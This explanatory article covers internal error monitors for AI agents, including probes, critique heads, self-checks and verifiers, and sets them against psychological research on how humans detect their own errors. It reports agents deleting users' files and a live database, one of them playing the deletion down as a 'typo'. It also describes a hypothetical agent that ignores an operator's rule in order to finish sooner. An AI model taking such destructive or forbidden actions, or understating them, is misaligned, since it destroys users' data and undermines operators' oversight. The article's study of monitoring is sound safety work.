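# Internal error monitors as an oversight layer in AI agents

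## What is an internal error monitor?

An internal error monitor is a component of an AI agent that scores the agent's own states or outputs for signs of error. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that its text has effects outside the conversation. The monitor may be a few thousand extra parameters attached to the model, or a second model as large as the first. In both cases it runs inside the agent during the task, so it can flag an error before a user finds the damage. People have a comparable faculty. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) defines it as the process that lets people detect and signal their errors as soon as they have responded.

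A case from August 2026 shows what an internal error monitor would have to do. A developer asked Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, to back up a computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent was apparently working in a Unix-style shell on a Windows machine, where the folder `C:\Users\` appears as `/c/Users/`. The agent took the unfamiliar path for a backup it had put in the wrong place and ran `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything under it without asking for confirmation, on the developer's whole profile folder. Afterwards it wrote, "Sorry, typo." A monitor could have scored the command as a probable error and held it back before the shell ran it. Several quite different components could do this, and explaining how they differ starts with what a model computes before it produces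 any text.

### From activations to actions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the numbers based on the preceding tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, or hidden states. After the top layer, an output layer converts the last list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Each visible token therefore comes with a much larger set of numbers that users don't see.

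Unlike a chatbot, an agent keeps working after its first reply. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, looks for tool calls in the model's text, executes them, and appends the results. The model then continues from the longer text. A run is one attempt at one task, from first step to last. The written records of runs used in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) contain user requests, the model's reasoning and replies, tool calls, the results of those calls, and system messages. An error can enter at any of these points, and through a tool call it can affect things outside the text, such as somebody's files.

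### Four designs, by how much they share with the agent

A probe sits closest to the agent's own computation, because it has no other input. It is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest kind, along with several more elaborate ones that they built at Google DeepMind. Take the activations $x_j$ of each token $j$ at one layer, multiply them by learned weights $w$, average over all $n$ tokens, and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1:

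$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $b$ is a learned offset. The probe raises an alarm if the score $s$ exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$. Engineers find $w$ and $b$ by running many labelled texts through the model and adjusting both until the scores match the labels, without changing the model.

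Kramár and colleagues labelled prompts by whether they sought help with cyberattacks. Labelling an agent's commands as right or wrong would produce an error monitor by the same steps, provided that the activations carry the difference, which has to be tested. Such a probe needs little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. It can also raise an alarm early. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built at Reflection AI scores every token as the model processes it, so it can flag a problem while the model is still reasoning towards a command. A plain average works poorly for a long run in which one line does all the harm, because thousands of harmless tokens dilute the signal. The Reflection AI probe instead carries a running summary from token to token, so each score depends on both the current activations and what came earlier. It has about 350,000 trainable numbers,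 a tiny fraction of the number in the model it monitors.

A critique head also shares the agent's model, but adds extra output layers to it. The ordinary output layer uses the model's final hidden states to choose the next token. The extra layers use the same hidden states to score the work so far, either at every token or once at the end of a step. Designers usually fit a probe to a finished model, but they can train a critique head together with the layers beneath it, which may change those shared layers in ways that make errors easier to detect. A many-layered probe on a frozen model is hard to distinguish from a small critique head.

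In self-monitoring, the model that acted is also prompted to judge the action, so no new components are needed. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a simple version in which the model, after each answer, must choose KEEP or WITHDRAW and then bet, or decline to bet, that the answer is correct. The model gives its judgment as text whenever the harness prompts for it, which for an agent could be before every tool call. If the prompt comes in the same conversation, the model has all the information it had when it acted, including the user's request and its earlier reasoning. In the backup case, this would have included the false assumption about `/c/Users/`.

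A fresh copy of the model has the same weights but not necessarily the same conversation. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an attempt to use such a copy as a monitor. The developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, for a script to clean up temporary files, and the agent, unasked, started a new copy of itself to check the script's safety. Anthropic's harness then classed the script as risky and switched to Opus 5, and later to Opus 4.8. So the model that ran the safety test was not the one that had written the script, and the test deleted 700 GB of Guillemot's data. Whether a check counts as self-monitoring can therefore depend on whether the harness switches models.

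A separate verifier shares the least with the model it checks. It is a model trained or prompted to judge from text whether an answer or a step is correct. Kramár and colleagues describe the prompted version, which appends the text to a fixed set of instructions, sends both to a language model, and parses the verdict. A critic is a verifier that monitors an agent while it works and predicts whether it will fail. The critic in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) makes a yes-or-no prediction and intervenes mid-run. Such a monitor is internal to the agent system but not to the model that acts.

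Alfano and colleagues point out that a text monitor can hold the model's output in a buffer and inspect it before the tool runs. This timing works well for `rm -rf`, because the command is complete but the files haven't been deleted yet. Each check uses a second model's computing time and adds some delay. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the system. They therefore also describe a cascade that applies two thresholds to a probe's score. Text that scores below the lower threshold passes, text above the upper one triggers an alarm, and only text in between goes to the language model.

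### Monitoring and control

An internal error monitor's score protects a user's files only if something acts on it. This reflects the distinction between monitoring and control, which the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens drew for human memory and researchers have since applied to language models. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) describes an object-level that does the work and a meta-level that holds a model of the object-level. In monitoring, information flows up from the object-level to the meta-level. In control, information flows down, and the meta-level starts an action, lets it continue or ends it. The paper compares the two to a telephone handset, where listening is monitoring and speaking is control. Speaking brings in no information about the other end of the line, so a system that guides its actions by its own performance needs monitoring that is logically separate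 from control.

The flow of information and the flow of control can each exist without the other. Nelson and Narens sketch a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. A probe that only writes its scores to a log is one example. The reverse arrangement is just as easy to build. A harness that requires human confirmation for every deletion exerts control without any information about which deletions are wrong.

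Monitoring can also come too late for control. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports on a developer who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database. The agent ran a command that begins by emptying the scratch database at a supplied address, but it supplied the address of the live database. Some minutes later, it interrupted its routine progress reports to say that it had to stop and check for damage, and then made the confession quoted in the headline. By then, the command had reset all 22 tables. The monitoring was accurate and useful to the developer, who had backups for part of the data, but the agent could no longer stop the command.

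Cacioli turns the distinction into a number, the withdraw delta:

$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{incorrect}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{correct})$$

A model that withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a delta of 0.5. A model that keeps every answer or withdraws every answer has a delta of zero. A zero is ambiguous because delta measures only what the model does with its answers. Cacioli considers keeping every answer consistent with monitoring that doesn't influence control, but a model with no information about its errors would behave the same way. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking for that information by other means, such as a probe.

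Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect measuring devices of their own internal processes, and introspective reports as data to explain. They compare this to an optician studying a telescope for its distortions as well as its valid output. A model's KEEP is also a self-report, and should likewise be treated as imperfect data to explain.

### Slips, mistakes and violations

There are several kinds of error, and a monitor that suits one may be useless for another. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason sorts errors by intention. When actions do not go as planned, the error is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. When they follow a plan that was inadequate, it is a mistake. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, adds violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule, and notes that they usually come from a well-meaning wish to get the job done.

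Guillemot's lost data looks like a slip. The plan was to test a deletion script safely, but according to the headline, the cause was a "variable collision", meaning that one variable name was used for two purposes. The incident in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* is an example of a mistake. The agent had to rebuild a testing environment in which some folders were junctions, or pointers to folders elsewhere. It treated them as real folders, followed them into the live files and deleted about 48,000 in under two minutes. It carried out its plan, but the plan was based on a false belief about the disk. The backup case is also a mistake by Reason's test, even though the agent spoke of a typo, because the command named the folder the agent had set out to remove. It would be a violation if an operator told an agent to ask before dropping any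 database table, and the agent noted the rule in its reasoning but ignored it because waiting would delay the migration.

These categories overlap. Reason classifies the misidentification of objects as a slip, which would move the junctions example to slips, and HSE acknowledges that some errors do not fit a single category. It is also unclear what words like "intended" and "deliberate" mean when applied to software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "cognitive errors" for observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour and explicitly does not assume human-like cognition. On that reading, "intended" can mean that the agent's written plan included the action, and "deliberate" can mean that the rule appeared in the agent's text and its reasoning worked around it.

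The type of error matters because the monitor has to make a different comparison to catch each one. It can catch a slip by checking the action against the plan, and the record of the run often contains both. A mistake passes that check, so the monitor needs a fact that the plan lacked, such as where a junction leads. To catch a violation, it needs the rule, since the result may look like a complete success.

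### Scoring a monitor

Suppose a monitor scores ten commands, two of them wrong. The wrong ones get 0.9 and 0.6. The eight right ones get 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The base rate, the share of cases that are errors, is 20%.

AUROC is the chance that the monitor scores a random error above a random non-error. Of the 16 possible pairs of a wrong command and a right one, the wrong command scores higher in 15. The exception is the pair in which the wrong command scores 0.6 and the right one 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1.0.

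AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working alarm needs one. At a threshold of 0.55, the monitor catches both errors and raises one false alarm, on a correct command. Its false-alarm rate, the share of error-free cases on which it raises an alarm, is one in eight, or 12.5%. At 0.8, it raises no false alarms but misses one of the two errors. Developers often choose a threshold based on how many false alarms they can tolerate. Alfano and colleagues, for example, set theirs so that the probe flags at most 5% of the harmless runs in a validation set.

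If the same monitor, still at 0.55, checks a thousand commands of which only two are wrong, its AUROC and false-alarm rate need not change. It still catches both errors, but it also flags one in eight of the 998 correct commands, which is about 125 false alarms. Two in three alarms were genuine at the old base rate, but fewer than one in sixty are at the new one. This is the usual situation, because a competent agent makes few errors per command. Reason observes that false positives are tolerated in many systems on the principle of "better safe than sorry", but also that false alarms erode operators' trust in their warning systems.

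### Helping the agent and checking the agent

A monitor can be used for performance monitoring or for oversight. Performance monitoring helps whoever is doing the task to do it well. According to Yeung and Summerfield, error monitoring helps people adjust their own conduct by making them more cautious in the short term and helping them learn in the longer term. An agent can similarly use a warning to retry or undo a step. Oversight checks the agent on behalf of someone else, who may be the user, the company that runs the system or a third party whom the agent could harm.

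Performance monitoring and oversight differ when an agent succeeds at something it should not be doing. A model that helps a user break into a network may execute every step correctly. A performance monitor would detect no errors, while the probes of Kramár and colleagues and of Alfano and colleagues are designed to flag such requests. Both kinds of monitor can use the same machinery, but they differ in the labels behind the score and in who receives the alarm. If only the agent receives the warning, it can ignore it, so oversight requires sending the signal somewhere the agent cannot overrule.

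This would have mattered little in the backup case, because the developer wanted the files kept and keeping them was also the task. It matters much more when the agent drops the table without permission, because dropping it finishes the migration sooner and only the operator has a reason to want the alarm.

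## How do people detect their own errors?

People notice many of their own errors without being told. A typist who hits the wrong key often knows it before looking at the screen. Psychologists study this ability mostly with very easy tasks that leave little time, so nearly every error is a slip that the participant would have avoided with another moment to look. The standard example is the flanker task, in which a participant sees a short row of letters and presses one key if the middle letter is H and another if it is S, ignoring the letters on either side. HHH is easy, but in SHS the outer letters correspond to the wrong key. Yeung and Summerfield report that the error rate on such rows can exceed 20% under modest time pressure.

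### Evidence that arrives after the response

In the 1960s the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt began to test how well people notice their errors when making fast choices. Without any feedback, people reliably corrected themselves by pressing the right key, sometimes within 10 to 20 milliseconds of pressing the wrong one. That is too little time to feel the key go down, recognise the mistake and plan a new movement, so the correcting movement must already have been under way. People made these fast corrections even when told not to. Most corrections are slower. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) reports that they took about 250 milliseconds on average in a 2002 experiment by Rabbitt.

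Rabbitt compared a decision to a committee that announces its result before all the votes are in. The remaining votes then reveal that the result was wrong. The drift-diffusion model, a common mathematical description of fast choices, gives this idea a precise form. The evidence $v$ starts at zero and changes with every sample that the person takes of the display:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \delta + cW$$

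Here $\delta$ is the drift, the display's average push in one direction, and $cW$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $c^2$. The person responds as soon as $v$ reaches an upper bound $\theta$ or a lower bound $-\theta$. Suppose the middle letter is H, the upper bound stands for H, the drift is 1 and the bounds are at 10 and −10. A run of negative noise can carry $v$ to −10 first, and the person presses the key for S. But the display still pushes $v$ up by 1 per sample, so on average $v$ returns to zero after 10 more samples and reaches the bound for H after 20. After a correct response, the same drift carries $v$ further beyond the bound already crossed. Evidence that arrives after the response therefore tends to contradict errors and confirm correct responses, so a later crossing of the opposite bound can serve as an error signal.

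If this is right, cutting off the late evidence should also impair error detection, and Rabbitt found that people corrected fewer errors when the display vanished sooner. In the 2002 experiment, young adults had to press a separate key whenever they noticed an error. With a second before the next display, they reported 79% of their errors, taking about 700 milliseconds each time. When the next display came 150 milliseconds after the error and they were told to ignore that display, they reported only 56%.

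Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues that shows the effect of the late evidence. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and pushed a handle towards a target about 20 centimetres to the left or right. The dots disappeared when the hand began to move, but people sometimes swerved to the other target halfway, more often from the wrong target to the correct one than the reverse. They must have been using information that had reached their eyes before the movement but had not yet affected the decision.

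### Two brain potentials

Electrodes on the scalp pick up a trace of the same process. A single recording is noisy, so researchers align many trials to the key press and average them. After errors, the average shows a negative dip over the front and middle of the head, called the error-related negativity (ERN). *The medial frontal cortex, performance monitoring, cognitive control, and decision making* (Kirschner and Ullsperger, 2024) reports that the ERN begins at about the moment of the response and peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds later, and that a reliable average needs at least about 12 error trials. The error positivity (Pe) follows over the back of the head and peaks some 200 to 400 milliseconds after the error.

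The ERN appears whether people see, hear or feel the stimulus, and whether they err with a hand, a foot or an eye. Its main source seems to be the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, especially a part called the anterior cingulate cortex in older papers and the midcingulate cortex in newer ones. The ERN comes before any outside feedback, so the brain must compute it from internal information. Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about what that information is.

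### Conflict between responses

Matthew Botvinick, Nick Yeung and their colleagues hold that the ERN reflects response conflict, the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses. They built a small neural network that performs the flanker task. Some of its units represent letters, others direct attention to the middle position, and two units stand for the two key presses. The two response units inhibit each other, and the network responds when either of them crosses a threshold. Conflict is a quantity that the researchers calculate from the activations $a$ of the units and the weights $w$ of the connections between them:

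$$\text{Conflict} = -\sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j w_{ij}$$

Inhibitory weights are negative, so the minus sign makes the result positive. With two responses, the formula reduces, apart from a constant factor, to $w \times a_1 \times a_2$, where $w$ is now the strength of the inhibition. If one response has an activation of 0.9 and the other 0.1, conflict is 0.09$w$. If both are at 0.5, conflict is 0.25$w$, almost three times as much, although the total activation is the same. Activations below zero count as zero, so a fully suppressed response adds no conflict.

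This table illustrates the timing. Its activations are invented, with $w$ set to 1 and a response threshold of 0.8, but they follow the pattern in the simulations of Yeung and colleagues.

| Moment | Correct trial: right key, wrong key | Conflict | Error trial: right key, wrong key | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the response | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.10 |
| At the response | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.16 |
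| Shortly after | 0.9, 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Later | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.09 |

On a correct trial, the two responses compete until the right one wins and suppresses the other, so conflict peaks before the key press. On an error trial, the wrong response crosses the threshold early. The middle letter then activates the right response while the wrong one is still active, so conflict peaks after the key press. In the simulations, the difference in conflict between error and correct trials peaked 80 milliseconds after the response, close to the time of the ERN.

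This account is attractive because it needs only a unit that multiplies two activations. The network doesn't have to store the right answer and compare it with the action. Yeung and colleagues calculated that such a unit could detect errors about as reliably as people do. The account also explains why the ERN is larger after errors on easy rows such as HHH than after errors on SHS, a result that at first seemed to refute it because SHS should produce more conflict. In the simulation, an unambiguous row activates the right response faster after the error, so the two responses overlap more strongly at that moment.

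Other results fit the conflict account less well. Some experiments also find a small negative potential after correct responses. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* (LoTemplio, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) describes work in which a harder task made this potential larger and the ERN smaller. If both reflected conflict, they should have changed in the same direction. However, the correct-trial potential is disputed. Some laboratories do not find it, and others attribute it to trials on which the wrong finger twitched before the right one pressed.

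### An outcome worse than expected

*The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (Holroyd and Coles, 2002) builds on research into learning in which Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. The monkeys learned to press a lever for a reward when a light came on. At first the neurons fired when the reward arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons fired at the light instead, and if the reward didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. The neurons appeared to track changes in how good an outcome the animal could expect. Temporal-difference learning, a family of learning algorithms, uses these changes as its error signal.

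Suppose a participant earns a point for each correct key press. A practised participant might expect 0.9 points at the start of a trial. As they press the wrong key, the expectation falls to 0.1, a change of −0.8. Holroyd and Coles propose that a drop in dopamine carries this change to the anterior cingulate cortex, where it produces the ERN and trains the system that selects actions. A beginner who doesn't yet know which key belongs to which letter expects 0.5 points both before and after the press, so the drop comes only with feedback that the answer was wrong. As people learn a task, the negative potential should therefore move from the feedback to the response, and Holroyd and Coles found that it did.

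Their account, unlike one based on conflict between responses, also covers the brain's reaction to feedback. In one experiment, people pressed a button when they thought a second had passed, then learned whether they were close enough. Negative feedback produced a potential much like the ERN, although no two responses were competing at the time. This resemblance is now weaker evidence for the account, because LoTemplio and colleagues report that the potential after feedback looks more like a positive response to good outcomes that is missing after bad ones. They also find mixed evidence for a link between dopamine and the ERN.

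### The action against the goal

The oldest explanation of the ERN is that the brain compares the response it made with the one it should have made. This explanation fell out of favour because it seemed to need an overseer in the brain that already knew the right answer, which left unclear why the person made the error at all. But the right answer may become available only after a hasty action has begun, as Rabbitt's late votes suggest.

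Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023), in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*, propose a mechanism for the comparison. They borrow the forward model from research on movement, where it means a process that predicts the result of a motor command. In their proposal, each possible action has its own forward model. When the brain selects an action, it sends one copy of the command to the muscles and another, the corollary discharge, back to the medial frontal cortex. There, the brain compares the copy with the prediction of the forward model for the action that fits the goal. If the two match, the action was right; if they don't, the brain produces an error signal without waiting for sensation from the hand.

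Evidence from patients gives this account some support. The ERN was largely normal in a person who had lost sensory feedback from the body, which suggests that the comparison uses the command rather than the felt movement. It was absent in patients with damage to the parts of the thalamus that would carry the copy back to the cortex, and these patients also detected their errors poorly. An experiment with skilled typists is also consistent with this account. Researchers secretly corrected some typing errors on the screen and inserted others into correctly typed text. The typists took responsibility for both the corrections and the inserted errors, but they slowed down only after errors their own fingers had made, even when the screen showed the right letter.

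### Recordings from single neurons

A scalp potential sums the activity of many thousands of cells, so it cannot show which of the three accounts is right. Recordings from single neurons come closer. They are possible in people when surgeons have placed electrodes in the brain for medical reasons, such as locating the origin of epileptic seizures. Fu and colleagues review such recordings alongside similar ones from macaque monkeys.

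Both species have error neurons in the medial frontal cortex. Some fire more after an error than after a correct response, and others fire less. The change is largest about 100 milliseconds after the action and comes before any feedback. In people, the signal appears first in the pre-supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing actions, and about 30 milliseconds later in the midcingulate cortex. Fu and colleagues interpret the two groups as detectors of mismatch and of match, which a comparison between command and goal would need.

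The human recordings also contain neurons that signal conflict while the person is still choosing, and these are different cells from the error neurons. This does not fit well with the simplest version of the conflict account, in which the same quantity rises before a hard correct response and after an error. Conflict could still be an input to the error neurons, but the brain seems to keep the two signals separate. Brain imaging could not have shown this because it blurs together events a fraction of a second apart.

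Researchers disagree about whether neurons in macaques signal conflict before a response. Most of the recordings come from the stop-signal task, in which the monkey prepares an eye movement and sometimes has to cancel it. Researchers have found no neurons that signal conflict before the response in this task. In a different task, where a distracting object attracted the monkeys' gaze, some researchers interpreted activity in the midcingulate cortex as conflict between two eye movements. Fu and colleagues consider that interpretation debatable. The disagreement may come from the tasks, since competition between starting and stopping one movement differs from competition between two movements. Recording from people during the stop-signal task would help, but no one had done this when Fu and colleagues wrote. Both humans and macaques have signals after the action that mark a correct response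 as a close call.

Evidence for the learning account is mixed. In a frontal area of the macaque brain that controls eye movements, error neurons are distinct from neurons that register gains and losses of reward, and only the error neurons predict the size of the ERN. In the midcingulate cortex, many of the neurons that respond to errors also respond when an expected reward fails to appear. Fu and colleagues suggest testing the account by checking whether dopamine neurons or frontal neurons signal an error first. If the dopamine neurons do, Holroyd and Coles are right about the order of events, and if the frontal neurons do, the dopamine system receives the error signal from them.

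Of the three accounts, the comparison account fits the neuron recordings best, but its proponents already knew those recordings when they developed it, so it still has to predict results they did not know. LoTemplio and colleagues doubt that a single account will be enough, and think that error detection and conflict monitoring may both contribute, together or under different conditions. Kirschner and Ullsperger describe recordings from two tasks that give some reason to expect variety. Some neurons signalled errors in much the same way in both tasks, while others did so in only one.

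### Correcting an error without noticing it

In an antisaccade task, a spot appears on one side of the screen and the participant has to look at the other side. People reflexively look at the spot, so they often make errors. In one experiment that Yeung and Summerfield describe, participants corrected every error by turning their eyes to the proper side, but noticed only half of their errors. The ERN was equally large whether or not they noticed the error, while the Pe appeared reliably only when they did.

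Correcting an error and knowing about it are therefore at least partly separate processes. Rabbitt's reaction times already showed the difference. Corrections are fast and hard to suppress, while reporting an error takes longer, suffers more from distracting tasks and declines more in normal ageing. Not everybody accepts that the two potentials have separate roles, and LoTemplio and colleagues cite experiments in which the ERN did vary with awareness.

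The Pe might measure people's sense of how likely they are to be wrong. In a further experiment, participants made difficult judgments of brightness under time pressure and said after each one whether it had been correct or an error. The experimenters varied the payments so that participants sometimes earned more by reporting errors freely and sometimes by reporting them only when sure. The results fitted a model in which people have a graded sense of how likely they are to be wrong and report an error when that likelihood passes a threshold, which they adjust according to the payments. The size of the Pe followed their error reports from trial to trial, but the size of the ERN did not. A probe with an adjustable threshold works the same way. In this model, a person who reports no error may still have had some evidence of one.

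### Slower after an error

After an error, people usually take longer over their next response. The traditional explanation of this post-error slowing is that they become more cautious, which in the drift-diffusion model means moving the bounds further from zero. With a drift of 1 and a noise variance of 10, the continuous version of the model gives an error rate of about 12% for bounds at 10 and −10, and an average decision time of just under 8 samples. Moving the bounds to 12 and −12 lowers the error rate to about 8% and raises the decision time to 10 samples. In the conflict account, high conflict after one response can directly widen the bounds for the next.

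The rival explanation is that people slow down after an error because errors are rare, and any rare event distracts them. On this view, part of their attention is still on the error when they make the next response, and an equally rare event unrelated to errors should slow them too. If people slow down out of caution, their next response should be more accurate, but if they are distracted, it should be no more accurate than usual, or less.

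Experiments have found both patterns. LoTemplio and colleagues discuss the psychologist Jan Wessel's compromise, in which an error first disrupts the task and only then leads to useful adjustments. If the next trial comes quickly, the person is still disrupted, but a longer pause gives the adjustments time to take effect. There is some evidence that accuracy after errors improves as the interval grows.

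In a meta-analysis that LoTemplio and colleagues cite, people with a larger ERN slowed down only slightly more than others after errors, with an average correlation of 0.20. The correlation across trials within the same person was 0.52, but that came from only 69 participants. None of the usual ways of calculating post-error slowing gives consistent results for the same person. Slowing down is also easy to mistake for an improvement in performance. LoTemplio and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy after errors instead, which few studies of the ERN have done.

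### What people miss

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks in which people choose between two known responses in less than a second. Yeung and Summerfield contrast this with a cyclist on a winding road, who makes hundreds of small adjustments to the handlebars and brakes, with no moment at which the decision ends and its evaluation can begin. Even in the laboratory, decision and evaluation are less separate than the models suggest, since a twitch in the wrong finger can produce an error potential even if the finger never presses the key. The brain also treats two movements that are equally far off target differently, depending on how much each one harms the task as a whole.

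People monitor their speech partly before they speak. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) cites a speaker who began to say "vertical", stopped after the first sound and said "horizontal". The interruption came too soon for the speaker to have heard the error and reacted to it. People also report errors in sentences they recite silently. In one experiment, participants read word pairs designed to make them swap the first sounds. They made fewer of these slips when the result would have been a taboo phrase, which suggests that they had formed the phrase internally and held it back.

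Speakers miss some of their own errors, and how many they miss depends on the kind of error. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that people correct 70 to 80% of errors in the sounds of a word but only 50 to 63% of errors in word choice. People also detect more errors in others' speech than in their own.

Slips are also easier to detect than mistakes. James Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, writes that mistakes "can pass unnoticed for long periods" and remain open to debate even after someone finds them. The drift-diffusion model suggests why, though it is best at describing quick choices and applying it here is a stretch. In the model, a slip happens when noise outweighs a drift towards the right choice, so waiting a little exposes it. In a hard judgment the drift is close to zero, so more time helps little. Yeung and Summerfield note that people in such tasks are often unsure whether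 they were right but rarely certain that they were wrong. A false belief is even harder to detect because it acts like a drift towards the wrong choice, which makes new evidence seem to confirm the error.

Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, summarises two experiments that measured the difference. Allwood (1984) asked 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. Rizzo and colleagues (1987) had 16 people search a database under two conditions and divided their mistakes into two types based on engineer Jens Rasmussen's levels of performance. People make rule-based mistakes when they apply a familiar solution to a situation it does not fit, and knowledge-based mistakes when they have no ready solution and have to work one out. The table gives the share of errors that people failed to detect, along with averages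 from SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an aviation-safety reference page that does not attribute them to a particular study.

| Source | Slips missed | Rule-based mistakes missed | Knowledge-based mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood (1984) | 13% | 48% | – |
| Rizzo and colleagues (1987), first condition | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Rizzo and colleagues (1987), second condition | 5% | 6% | 32% |
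| SKYbrary averages | 14% | 27% | 30% |

The figures agree less closely than Reason's remark suggests. In the first condition of the database experiment, people missed slips and mistakes at about the same rate. The samples are also small, and thinking aloud may change what people notice. Still, whenever the rates differ by much, people miss more mistakes than slips. The gap widens when people have to correct their errors as well as detect them. SKYbrary estimates that people detect and correct about 70% of errors in routine actions, 50% of rule-based mistakes and 25% of knowledge-based ones.

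People also detect slips and errors of method in different ways. Allwood's participants detected 64% of their slips through a sudden realisation that something was wrong, but only 23% of their errors of method. They found another 26% of the method errors because a result looked odd. Detecting mistakes thus depends more on their consequences, which can mislead. According to SKYbrary, the immediate feedback after a rule-based mistake is that "you got what you asked for". The agent that deleted the wrong folder during a backup got the same kind of feedback, because its command ran exactly as written.

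Outside the laboratory, people rely heavily on consequences and on each other to notice their errors. *Detection of Everyday Errors* draws on a diary study by the psychologist Abigail Sellen, who collected nearly 600 slips and mistakes. According to Alexander's summary of Sellen's work, 75 people kept records, and they noticed about 40% of the errors from the outcome and only 11% from the action itself. Another 8% came to light because the environment blocked the action, and someone else pointed out about 16%. A diary can contain only errors that came to light, so it must understate the share that people miss. In a hospital study by Barker (1962), an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who had noticed none of them.

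Alexander found a similar pattern in incident reports from pilots. Few of the reports concerned slips, probably because pilots corrected most slips before they became reportable. Most of the lapses and mistakes came to light only when air traffic control intervened. The selection of cases exaggerates this contrast, but the contrast still points to what aviation concluded long ago, that someone with different information has to check where the pilot's own monitoring is weak.

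### Five tests for an artificial monitor

The strengths and weaknesses of human error monitoring suggest five tests that an AI agent's error monitor should pass.

1. It signals an error without outside feedback. Rabbitt's participants knew that they had pressed the wrong key although nobody told them. A component that only repeats a failed software test or a user's complaint is passing on somebody else's detection. To check this, an evaluator can record the monitor's score before any result comes back.

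2. Its signal is specific to this action. Hard tasks produce more errors, so a monitor can do fairly well by recognising hard tasks, without any information about whether this attempt went wrong. The human recordings contain separate neurons for conflict and for error, and an artificial monitor needs a similar separation. The fair comparison is between right and wrong attempts at the same task.

3. It comes in time. An ERN that peaks after the key press is early enough to help with a correction but too late to prevent the press. That is acceptable for a typing error and useless for `rm -rf`. The deadline depends on the action, and for an irreversible one it falls before the harness executes the command.

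4. It changes behaviour for the better. Post-error slowing shows how easily a reaction can pass for an improvement. An agent that pauses, apologises or tries again after a warning has reacted to it, but only its results, compared with those of the same agent without the warning, show whether the warning helped. The comparison has to include the correct actions that false alarms disturb.

5. It measures against the right goal. In the account of Fu and colleagues, an error is a mismatch between the action and the action that the goal requires. If the goal is wrong, a perfect comparison finds no mismatch. The nurses in Barker's study may well have given each dose just as they intended, and an agent that deletes the folder it meant to delete passes the same check. The standard has to come from what the user or operator wanted, and the agent's own plan is an imperfect record of that.

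## Do language models register conflict and doubt without an added monitor?

An error monitor would be easier to build if the agent's model already detected some of its own errors. People notice their own slips, and a language model might have learned to do something similar in training. That idea contains three claims: the model's activations carry a signal of conflict or doubt, the model can report the signal, and the model uses it to decide what to do. One can be true without the others, just as people sometimes correct an error without noticing it.

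There is good evidence that language models have internal signals of conflict and doubt, and fair evidence that some models use the doubt signals when deciding whether to answer. The evidence that models can report their own internal states is weak, because in many of the experiments the model could infer the right report from the text alone.

### Interference in the Stroop task

In the Stroop task, a person sees a colour word such as RED in blue ink and has to name the ink. Reading is so automatic that the word interferes. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models a text version, with a written colour label in place of the ink, and compared the results with published data from people. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour agreed to 55.5% when they disagreed, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. In most of their errors, the models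 answered with the word itself, which they did on 37.6% of the conflict trials, compared with 4.2% for people.

Larger models seem to handle conflict better. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict reduced performance by only 4.3 percentage points more than it did in people, and the uncertainty interval for this difference includes zero. With so few models, a moderate gap could still exist. The human comparison is also rough, since people saw real ink and had to respond quickly.

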